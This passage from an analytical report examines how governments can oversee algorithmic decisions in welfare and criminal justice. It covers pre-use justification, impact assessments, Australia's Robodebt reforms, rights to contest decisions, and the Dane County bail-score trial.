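Green wants governments to guard against an algorithm's harms before they use it, so that less depends on how carefully staff review its results. Under this proposal for institutional oversight, an agency could not use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it had justified the choice in writing and the public or an elected body had approved it. A promise that staff will review the results would not count as a justification.

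### What the agency would have to show

The agency would have to address in its report whether it should use the algorithm for this decision at all and how staff should use it.

To decide whether it should use an algorithm, the agency first rules out uses that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. Green includes police facial recognition and predictive policing among these. If the use isn't ruled out, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

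A decision needs discretion when officials must balance vague or conflicting goals in cases that nobody could classify in advance. Machine learning may therefore suit a pure prediction, but not a decision that weighs a prediction against other considerations. An algorithm is trustworthy if tests on the task it will be used for show that it is accurate and fair, if outsiders can examine its code, training data and development, and if the agency can properly measure the outcome the algorithm predicts. Agencies need stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Staff confidence in an algorithm doesn't show that it is trustworthy, because people often distrust accurate predictions and trust bad ones.

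| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | Staff decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | Staff decide without the algorithm |
| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | Staff decide; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

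Real cases will fall between these extremes. Green warns that too much human involvement could make results worse when a trustworthy algorithm handles a decision that needs little discretion.

If staff will use the algorithm to make decisions, the agency also needs experimental evidence that they can check it as expected and that decisions improve. It must plan to keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by looking for racial disparities in overrides. Without this evidence, the agency may not add the algorithm to its staff's decisions. Green found that no existing policy required such tests before use.

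This default favors the existing process, because staff who work without an algorithm don't have to prove that they decide well. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its work in other ways. But the agency might not make those reforms. A fairer version of the proposal would also require the agency to measure its current error rate.

### A fraud score under these tests

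The fraud software in the earlier example gives each claimant a score out of 100 and is wrong in 10% of cases. Suppose the agency wants to stop payment to anyone with a high score unless a caseworker objects.

1. **Red lines.** Lawmakers might ban scores that use nationality, as the Dutch childcare model did. Suppose this one does not.
2. **Discretion.** Choosing which files to read is close to pure prediction, but stopping someone's rent money means judging her circumstances. The agency would have to narrow its plan and use the score only to select files.
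3. **Trustworthiness.** The agency knows about fraud only among people it has investigated. If investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, the software may have learned where they looked instead of where fraud happens. If the vendor also keeps its method secret, the plan stops here.
4. **Staff.** Suppose the vendor opens its code and the data hold up. In a trial, caseworkers catch 30% of the software's errors and wrongly change 5% of its correct results, which raises the error rate from 10% to 11.5%. The plan stops until the agency finds a better way for them to work.

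The last step can delay an improvement for claimants. If caseworkers without the software are wrong in 12% of cases, the combination is slightly better than what claimants have now. But Green requires evidence both that decisions improve and that reviewers can do their job, and these reviewers add more errors than they remove. Claimants would still face the 12% error rate while the agency worked on the problem.

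### Who approves the plan

Green's model for city departments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A department that wants to use surveillance technology must first publish a report describing the technology's uses, impacts and governance. The City Council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. Green suggests notice-and-comment for state and federal agencies. In this US procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

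Councillors can refuse to approve an algorithm, but under notice-and-comment the agency itself makes the final decision. Opponents then have to persuade a court that the agency broke the procedure or ignored public comments. Even a win may not last. Arkansas, for example, could have consulted the public properly and then readopted its home care algorithm.

Green also expects written justification to change who gets the blame. If a fraud score harmed people, the debate would be about why the agency's leaders adopted it. Leaders who had no evidence that staff could catch its errors could not fairly blame staff for missing them. In Detroit, this requirement would have forced the police chief to justify facial recognition in writing before police used it in Robert Williams's case.

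### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who co-wrote the study of automation bias in the AI Act, also thinks reviewers are unreliable but focuses on the institutions around them. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this as democracies plan for bad officeholders. Democracies limit terms of office, split up power, require reasons and let courts review what officials do.

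A benefits agency could apply this by requiring two caseworkers to agree before it stops a payment. It could also rotate caseworkers, make them record their reasons and have an outside body check a sample of their decisions. These checks continue after launch, so they might expose a reviewer who was alert during the trial but careless a year later, which Green relies on monitoring to do.

Extra reviewers help only if they judge independently. Several people approved the arrest of Robert Williams, each relying on the one before, and two caseworkers who see the same score may make the same mistake. Laux's checks therefore need testing as much as a single reviewer does, and an agency could test them as part of the evidence Green demands. Green's red lines are meant to keep out algorithms that agencies should not use, which Laux's checks can't do.

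### Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Canada already requires something like the report Green proposes. Before a federal department uses an automated decision system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and the safeguards. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry stricter requirements, such as outside peer review and a final decision by a human. The department publishes the result.

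But the department scores itself, and the score mainly determines which safeguards it must add. At the upper levels, one of those safeguards is a human decision-maker, but the department doesn't have to show that this person will catch errors. Good answers about safeguards also lower the score, so a department could in principle reach a lower level just by describing its safeguards well.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator but don't need its permission. An agency could accurately describe a review process that catches almost no errors and still comply. For benefit systems,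 these duties start in December 2027, so there is no record yet of how agencies carry them out.

Lord Clement-Jones proposed compulsory impact assessments for all public authorities in the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill from the 2024–26 session.

### Australia's promised framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation in government, which Carney reproduces. First, the government should consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. Second, it should consider creating a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. Neither recommendation would require agencies to get approval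 before using an algorithm, so even full compliance would fall short of Green's proposal.

The independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted both recommendations but implemented neither, according to Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Carney criticises its consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement. The department also asked in the paper how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information, although the Commission had called for open algorithms without that qualification.

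In a July 2026 statement on the Attorney-General's Department website, ministers listed a framework to "better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies" among their AI safety priorities. The Attorney-General is to lead the work. A framework need not be a law, and Carney thought the plan had too little detail to justify real optimism. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a draft.

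Some rules already apply. Under Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) guidance, agencies should justify any bill that leaves the choice of automated decisions to later regulations, because parliamentary scrutiny committees generally expect the Act itself to name those decisions. An agency must then defend its legal power to automate, but not the accuracy of its software. A government policy updated in December 2025 requires agencies to assess the impact of AI before they use it, but *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) points out that most automated decision-making doesn't involve AI. The policy would have covered neither Robodebt nor the aged care algorithm.

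Chaney introduced her own Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would do the following, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026):

- generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions;
- require a risk assessment before an agency automates significant decisions;
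- require notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected;
- require that people can override high-risk systems;
- create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit them.

The bill is still before Parliament, and OPAX lists no stage after the day Chaney introduced it. Like the aged care override bill, it cannot pass the House of Representatives without Labor's support.

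Chaney's policy paper comes closer to Green's proposal than the government's plan does, especially in its limit on automating discretion. It also says that agencies should publish a system's weights and pre-launch test results, and accepts that some uses may be unacceptably risky. For high-risk systems, though, the paper still mandates human oversight, with stronger safeguards than most such mandates. A person must check each decision and can change it, but the paper doesn't propose testing how well that person performs.

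Voters may prefer human oversight to public disclosure. Of the 761 people in her electorate who answered a survey by Chaney, an MP, nearly 85% wanted human oversight of all automated decisions, while nearly 65% supported publishing details of how each system works. The respondents chose to take part and don't represent Australia. Still, their preferences are similar to the results of the American experiment, in which an overseer did more than public notice to make a program's decisions seem legitimate.

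### Whether agencies comply

The number of completed assessments is a poor measure of success. An agency that drops a bad idea halfway through the questionnaire usually has nothing to publish, so a public list of assessments consists mainly of systems that went ahead and doesn't show how many others the process stopped, if any.

Failures to comply are easier to document. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that suspends or cancels unemployment payments when people miss their obligations. From April 2022 the law made cancellation optional instead of compulsory, but the employment department did not change its system to match. According to Carney's summary of the Ombudsman's August 2025 findings, the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem. It had also gone more than three years without introducing a "digital protection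 framework" that Parliament had required by law in 2022, and nobody had enforced that requirement.

Rules that are not in legislation may work no better. Chaney's policy paper cites research from an Australian centre on automated decision-making suggesting that not all departments and agencies follow the government's AI policy. Disclosure duties are also hard to check from outside, as New York's hiring law showed. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies will have to state what kinds of decisions computer programs make and what personal information the programs use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). These disclosures won't show whether the programs work.

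Governments sometimes withdraw or refuse a system. In May 2026 Australia announced that it would replace the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which decides whether an unemployed person gets intensive help or is left largely to a self-service website. Its formula is secret, and Carney notes that there are no data on its accuracy and that staff do not routinely override it. The instrument would fail Green's transparency test, but it has operated for decades, so a duty to justify only new algorithms would not have covered it.

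Several US jurisdictions have banned police facial recognition or predictive policing. Green attributes these bans to local campaigns that overcame strong resistance from agencies. The bans show that elected bodies can reject these technologies, but organised opposition seems to have mattered more than any paperwork required of the police.

### Could approval legitimise a bad system?

An agency could cite an approved report to defend an algorithm, just as it now cites its human reviewers. Robodebt had Cabinet's approval, and ministers quoted an Ombudsman's report in its defence. Carney mentions that some researchers have serious reservations about impact assessments because they give harmed people no remedy.

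Green's version is less vulnerable to this than a questionnaire. If an agency falsely claims that caseworkers catch 60% of a score's errors, an opponent with access to the trial data can disprove it, whereas "a human makes the final decision" is true however badly the human performs. This advantage disappears if the agency controls the data, as DHS did when it left averaging out of its Cabinet proposal. Documents may also reassure the public less than human reviewers do, since Martin and Waldman found that impact statements did not generally make companies' algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate.

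The public can also approve a cruel system. People on benefits are a minority, and voters may like a system that promises to catch cheats. Carney adds that a government can largely control the public story about a scheme it is sponsoring. Politicians also draw the red lines that are supposed to protect minorities from this. Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, 62 civil society organisations asked it for outright bans. Green reports that the proposal banned some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and allowed most of the others as "high-risk". A vote at least makes politicians answer publicly for a harsh system, though that does little for people who have already lost their payments.

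### Secrecy and delay

Carney thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably give adequate protection in theory. Governments have never treated them as a serious option, partly because of cost and delay. Secrecy is another obstacle. Carney expects that when a scheme is supposed to save billions, the government will reveal nothing until it announces the scheme, so nobody outside can examine it beforehand.

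The delay is easier to defend. A three-month review would have held back about 260,000 cases at Robodebt's pace of 20,000 a week. Correction afterwards was far slower, and Carney calculates that only about one robodebt in 2,000 reached a full tribunal review. Delaying a system that works would deny people its benefits for the same three months, so a long review makes most sense where an agency plans to act quickly against many people.

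As a compromise, Carney suggests that a government should launch such a scheme as a trial and change it in response to the people it affects. The finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink. Robodebt's early trials produced alarming results and DHS went ahead anyway, so a trial protects people only if someone outside the agency can stop the scheme from going ahead. Carney also doubts that consultation will do much, since governments tend to use "co-design" to get token approval for decisions they have already made.

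### Budgets, structure and risk levels

Since the Royal Commission, Australia has also created a tribunal that can refer systemic problems to ministers and departments, revived the Administrative Review Council, which can investigate them, and given officials a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Carney concludes that these reforms protect individuals better and might help with systemic errors, though they have yet to be tested on those, but do little about the reasons governments build such schemes. The Ombudsman, for example, already had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them.

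One of those reasons is the budget. Carney cites the researcher Jacob Priergaard, who explains that DHS delivered benefits under policies that another department set. When Cabinet demanded savings, DHS could find them only by making its service cheaper or by pursuing more people for debts, and automation did both. An agency under this pressure will write its justification to fit the savings it has promised, so Green's proposal depends heavily on a reviewer outside the agency who doesn't need those savings.

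Carney therefore wants a regulator with enforcement powers, and thinks highly of a design by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng. The body they propose would review individual cases on request and high-profile cases automatically. It would also check continuously that systems still work as intended, without having to wait for complaints.

Canada, the EU and Chaney match safeguards to a system's level of risk. Carney rejects this for welfare. Centrelink's income apportionment error was small in any one fortnight, so an official might have rated the calculation low-risk, but the errors built up over years and across a huge number of people. An error of A$10 a fortnight for 100,000 people adds up to A$26 million in a year. Officials would also have to decide how large a loss matters to someone on benefits, and people with little money may feel an accusation of debt more deeply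 than officials expect. Carney would base regulation on the harms people suffer, including the time they spend dealing with online systems and their loss of control.

This is a good argument against rating risk by the size of a single error. It is weaker against risk levels in general, because an assessment that multiplied the size of the error by the number of people affected and the years it might go unnoticed would have put apportionment near the top. A regulator with 20 auditors and several hundred systems must also choose which to audit first, and can't do that from a list of harms without deciding which harms are worst. For welfare, it would be safer to give every system the basic protections, such as published rules and accuracy tests, and use risk only to decide which systems to audit first.

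## Giving affected people the means to contest decisions

An agency that tests its software thoroughly can still wrongly cut off someone's rent money, because sometimes only that person knows the relevant facts. Contestability is people's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and get it reversed. Crick treats it as one of three tests of human involvement, along with controllability and authority.

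Contesting a decision differs from internal review, in which another official at the agency reexamines the case. That official may be more careful than the first but often works from the same file. Suppose software wrongly suspends 100 claimants. The file shows the mistake in 40 cases, but in the other 60 the claimant would have to explain something, for example that the man registered at her address is a lodger and not a partner. Even a perfect reviewer who reads only the file can correct just 40 of the errors, and the agency has to hear from the claimants to correct the rest.

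### Six things a challenge needs

| What the person needs | Why | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To respond in time | Michigan sent fraud letters to people who had long since stopped claiming |
| Reasons | To know what to dispute | Dutch parents asked what mistake they had made and got no answer |
| Access to the evidence | To check the data and the calculation | Houston's teachers could not examine the formula behind their scores |
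| Suspension of the penalty | To afford the wait | Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund after he had protested |
| An independent decision-maker | To be heard by someone free to disagree with the agency | Centrelink managers wanted officers to ignore evidence that no debt existed |
| A remedy | To recover what she lost | Karl Williams sued Michigan too late to claim damages |

Each step depends on the ones before it, so someone who never receives the letter can't benefit from a fair tribunal. If each of the six steps works for 80% of the people who reach it, only about 26% of those wrongly affected get a remedy. If one step fails for everyone, nobody gets a remedy, however good the other five are.

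Carney describes how Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) kept people from reaching the tribunal during Robodebt. People could apply to the tribunal only after DHS had made a formal decision and reviewed it internally. DHS often declined to make a formal decision, or delayed making one when people pressed for it. It also insisted that the original decision-maker reconsider the case first, which no law required. Jobseekers still cannot ask the tribunal to review how the Job Seeker Classification Instrument has classified them, because the classification does not count as a final decision.

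Long delays can effectively deny people a review. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, aims to finish 70% of its formal internal reviews within 49 days, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. The advice service Basic Rights Queensland says its clients wait six months or much longer, some of them without income. National Legal Aid's *Submission to Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* (2025) proposes a legal limit of 90 days.

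Suspending a penalty while someone contests it makes delay less harmful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. This also gives the agency a reason to answer quickly, since it must wait to collect the money.

### Kaminski and Urban's design choices

US proposals for regulating AI have mostly focused on whole systems, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals should also have a right to challenge decisions about them. They base this right on due process, the constitutional guarantee that Loomis and Bauserman invoked, but would adapt it to automated decisions in areas such as lending and university admissions.

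They distinguish two choices that lawmakers have to make. The first is between rules, which fix the details in advance ("the agency must reply within 30 days"), and standards, which leave someone to decide later what they require ("the agency must reply within a reasonable time"). The second is whether the law mainly guarantees a procedure, such as a hearing, or also gives people a substantive right, meaning a test that the decision itself has to pass. An example of a substantive right is the right to keep a benefit unless the agency can prove what you earned.

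Combining the two choices gives four basic designs, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with existing procedures:

- Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must settle the dispute within 90 days at most and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime.
- Under US copyright law, a website removes material when someone complains that it infringes copyright. If the person who posted it objects, the website restores it within about two weeks unless the complainant sues.
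- Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to remove links about them, and the company weighs their privacy against the public's interest.
- Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but says little about how an organisation must handle the challenge.

The credit card law is probably the best model for benefits, because it sets deadlines and protects people's money while they wait. Detailed rules are also easier to use without a lawyer than a standard open to interpretation. But an agency can obey them mechanically, for instance by sending everyone the same unhelpful reply just before the deadline.

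A substantive right does little without a workable procedure for enforcing it. The Social Security Act gave Robodebt recipients a strong right by basing their benefits on actual income in each fortnight, but they lacked an effective way to enforce it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

In February 2025 the EU's highest court set out what an organisation has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give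 her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

The judges held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because a formula is not a concise and intelligible explanation. They suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

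A benefits agency could follow that suggestion by writing: "Your fraud score was 83. Without the wages we recorded for you in March, it would have been 61." A claimant who lost her job in January would then know to dispute the March wages.

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its decision simply by citing trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to learn how his COMPAS score was calculated.

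This kind of explanation helps people find wrong facts more than bad formulas. An older person with dementia might learn that her ability to shower lowered her care funding. She still could not tell whether the formula gives showering too much weight, because judging that takes an expert with access to the formula and data on many people. The duty to explain is also tied to automated decisions under Article 22, so an agency could try to avoid it and the article's other safeguards by adding a caseworker.

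### Why 210 rulings did not stop Robodebt

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors in the whole system. Challenges to Robodebt repeatedly uncovered such errors, but DHS kept using the system.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could replace an agency's decision with its own. Shorten, who later became the minister overseeing government services, says in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging income. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that one member, Carney, reasoned that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averages were not strong enough evidence of one. By Carney's count, about 210 first-level tribunal rulings went against the scheme. DHS appealed none of them, although Carney said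 it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake.

Each ruling applied only to the debt before the tribunal. First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps to a ruling that DHS had to apply to everyone. By not appealing, DHS lost roughly one debt in every 3,800 and kept the rest. The Royal Commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

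Elizabeth Bundy, who ran DHS's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The person in charge of reviews had therefore not read the best argument in favour of the people requesting them.

Australia's new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant points of law or policy. When it refers a systemic problem to an agency, the agency has three months to report what it has done. Carney notes that second-level benefit hearings are now private too, so the public depends on the tribunal to choose the right cases to publish. The tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

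The first referral concerned income apportionment, an older Centrelink error. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, but the Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry. The new powers make problems harder to hide but don't require anyone to fix them.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

Services Australia processed about 3.7 million claims in the year to June 2024. The tribunal received 4,741 appeals about social security payments, or roughly one for every 780 claims. The ratio is only a rough guide, since people can also appeal against debts and cancellations. The Administrative Review Council gives these figures for the tribunal's first level:

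| Year to June | Appeals received | Decisions changed | Changed as a share of received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,831 | 2,028 | 23% |
| 2022 | 6,694 | 1,770 | 26% |
| 2023 | 7,433 | 1,954 | 26% |
| 2024 | 4,741 | 2,333 | 49% |

The success rate of appeals seems to have nearly doubled in the last year. Rulings against apportionment contributed, but changed decisions rose by only 19%, while new appeals fell by 36%. Some of that year's changed decisions probably came from earlier appeals, which would inflate the rate.

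The department also appeals when it loses, and took 216 cases to the tribunal's second level between mid-2020 and mid-2024. This makes its silence over Robodebt look even more deliberate.

Less is known about who appeals. Benefit applicants were the group most likely to appear before the old tribunal without a lawyer, according to a submission the Council cites. Services Australia publishes no figures on internal reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many people give up at that stage. Carney argues that complicated procedures are hardest on people with the least money, education and confidence in dealing with officials, but adds that researchers have not yet shown this for appeals in Australia.

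As with the aged care reviews, a high success rate among appellants doesn't measure how often an agency is wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 decisions and receive 100 appeals, and a tribunal that never errs upholds 50 of the appeals against each agency. Both agencies have the same success rate on appeal, but one could have made far more errors than the other among the 9,900 decisions that nobody appealed.

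| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 50 (10% of them) | 50 (1% of them) |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Success rate on appeal | 50% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 5% | 50% |

The success rates are identical, but Agency B is wrong ten times as often. The people it wronged may have received worse letters or been too ill to appeal.

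In the extreme case of Robodebt, none of the debts Carney counts had a legal basis, but only about 400 reached the tribunal. If about 210 of those ended in a ruling against the scheme, an observer might have guessed that half the debts were lawful. The other cases may have ended on different grounds, but their results would have been a poor guide to whether the scheme was legal.

### Does contesting burden people who are already harmed?

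Green objects that review after a decision puts the burden on people the algorithm has already harmed. A claimant who has lost her rent money must find time, documents and perhaps a lawyer to correct a mistake she did not make. The appeal figures support this objection, since most people with a wrongful robodebt never reached the tribunal.

The objection is decisive against relying on appeals alone, but Kaminski and Urban do not propose that. It is weaker against giving people a chance to respond before they lose anything, as long as silence is not treated as proof against them, as it was in Robodebt.

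**Automatic review** would send some decisions to an independent body without anyone having to ask. Reviewing one robodebt in 100 would have covered about 7,900 cases, 20 times as many as reached the tribunal, and included people who never complained. The reviewer would have to contact these people, though, to learn the facts that only they knew.

**Group claims** let people share the cost of a lawyer and combine evidence. A thousand claimants might be able to show that software flags foreigners more often, which a single claimant cannot do. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes that the law recognise a group right to contest AI systems. Court action can still be slow, as Robodebt's class action showed.

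Legal aid pays for test cases that no individual could afford, such as Deanna Amato's. Carney writes that even then, the legal aid solicitors and an experienced barrister did not know exactly how Robodebt worked. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider legal aid's public role in such cases when it next reviewed legal aid funding. Carney warns that no law guarantees money for test cases or prevents a future government from barring legal aid commissions from bringing them.

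**A duty to correct similar cases** would most directly address what went wrong at the tribunal. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments identify significant rulings and bring them to senior officials. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* says every agency should learn from tribunal decisions. A stronger rule would give an agency a fixed period either to appeal a ruling or to correct every decision that rests on the same error. Agencies need the option to appeal because a tribunal member may be wrong, and they should not have to rewrite 100,000 decisions because of one member's mistake.

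Governments may resist such a duty because of the cost. Carney reports that Britain refused to change Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after adverse findings about how it counted irregular earnings, saying that rebuilding the system would be too expensive. An agency also has to be able to find the similar cases. DHS had not labelled its Robodebt files, so staff had to count the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission by searching debt records by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. An agency that records the rule and data that produced each decision can use a database search to find the others affected.

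## Testing whether reviewers improve outcomes

An agency that relies on reviewers needs to know how often decisions go wrong under three arrangements: staff alone, the algorithm alone, and staff using the algorithm. It has to measure all three against the same outcome on similar cases. In the earlier fraud score example, caseworkers were wrong in 12% of cases without the software and 11.5% with it, while the software alone was wrong in 10%. An agency that compared only the first two figures would conclude that the combination works and miss that the software made fewer errors on its own.

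A meta-analysis of experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that, on average, people using AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. For courts, the review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) distinguishes how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and how it changes judges' decisions. It concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Evidence that a score is accurate doesn't show that it changes decisions, because judges may ignore it.

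Agencies' routine records can't replace the comparison either, because they don't contain the correct answer for each case. If reviewers override 10% of an algorithm's recommendations, those overrides could all be corrections or all be new mistakes. A training record shows that a caseworker attended a course on automation bias, but not whether she now resists it. A satisfaction survey measures whether staff like the software, which they may do even if it makes their decisions worse.

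### The selective labels problem

At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a prosecutor asked for a $300 cash bond for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. According to PBS Wisconsin, the court commissioner called it "a close call" and followed a risk score's recommendation to release him without a deposit. Court records would show whether he then missed court again, but if the commissioner had set bail and the man had stayed in jail because he couldn't pay, nobody could have found out how he would have behaved if released.

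The decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and police rearrest 160 of those released. The court made 160 mistaken releases, but its mistaken detentions could number anywhere from 0 to 200. The judge presumably jailed the 200 because they seemed riskier, perhaps for reasons not recorded in the file, so researchers can't safely assume that they would have behaved like the 800.

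Benefits agencies have a milder version of the problem. If a caseworker stops a payment and the claimant doesn't appeal, the file may not show whether she was entitled to it. An investigator can often find out later from payslips, but nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### The Dane County trial

The mid-Atlantic bail study dealt with selective labels by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone. A randomised trial can avoid that extrapolation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County showed judges a risk score in a randomly chosen half of eligible bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, calls this the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

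The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from one to six, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit, to the commissioner, who makes the decision.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. They could calculate the score's recommendation even in cases where the commissioner never saw it.

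| Commissioner's decision and score's recommendation | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Commissioner chose a signature bond, score recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Commissioner chose bail, score recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases in which they disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

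Commissioners gave a signature bond in about 75% of cases whether or not they saw the score. Seeing the score made them agree with it more often, but agreement alone doesn't show whether their decisions improved.

To find that out, the researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who is then rearrested, and bail for someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. The second kind is invisible, but the method can still measure how the score changes it. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people, with these results:

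1. With the score hidden, the commissioner gives 750 people a signature bond. Police rearrest 150 of them and the other 600 stay out of trouble.
2. With the score shown, the commissioner again gives 750 people a signature bond. This time police rearrest 140, and 610 stay out of trouble.
3. Some unknown number of people in each half, N, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because chance decided who went into which half, N should be about the same in both.
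4. The number given unnecessary bail is therefore N − 600 with the score hidden and N − 610 with it shown. The difference is 10, whatever N is.
5. Showing the score has prevented 10 mistaken releases and 10 unnecessary bail decisions, or 20 errors per 1,000 cases.

The method measures only the difference in the number of errors between the two halves, not the total in either. People can also weigh the two types of error differently. If unnecessary bail is w times as bad as a release followed by rearrest, the score in this example reduces the harm by 10 + 10w.

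The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, chance must decide whether the commissioner sees the score, which the design guaranteed. Second, the score must affect people's behaviour only through the bail decision. This is less certain, because prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, and a lawyer might have told a client about it. Commissioners could also impose conditions such as drug testing, which the analysis leaves out. Third, a score shown in one case must not affect decisions in another. If commissioners applied what they learned from visible scores to cases where the score was hidden, the two groups of cases would look too similar and the trial would understate the score's effect. The researchers used only first arrests to reduce this risk.

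### What the trial found

Showing commissioners the score did not significantly change the error rate. This held both when the score recommended bail and when it didn't, so commissioners were not reliably choosing the right recommendations to override.

The score never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance is harder to estimate. Cases in which the score and the commissioner agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. When the commissioner gave a signature bond against the score's advice, researchers know what the defendant did next. When the commissioner set bail but the score recommended a signature bond, they don't know what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible results for those cases and used both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

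Even so, the researchers could show that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the commissioners imposed, whether or not they saw the score. For new crimes, the evidence clearly favoured commissioners working alone over the score alone if unnecessary bail was treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by rearrest. Below that threshold the data were inconclusive, and they did not clearly favour the score at any ratio tested. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), also examined violent crime, for which the threshold was 0.35.

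Commissioners avoided some of the unnecessary bail that the score would have imposed, which supports having a reviewer. But they did about as well without the score, so the result doesn't support giving it to them.

The Dane County trial and the mid-Atlantic study made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The mid-Atlantic study compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, the score recommended bail in 36% of cases and commissioners set it in 25%, and a stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail. The trial tested the county's cutoff for recommending bail as well as how accurately the score ranks people by risk.

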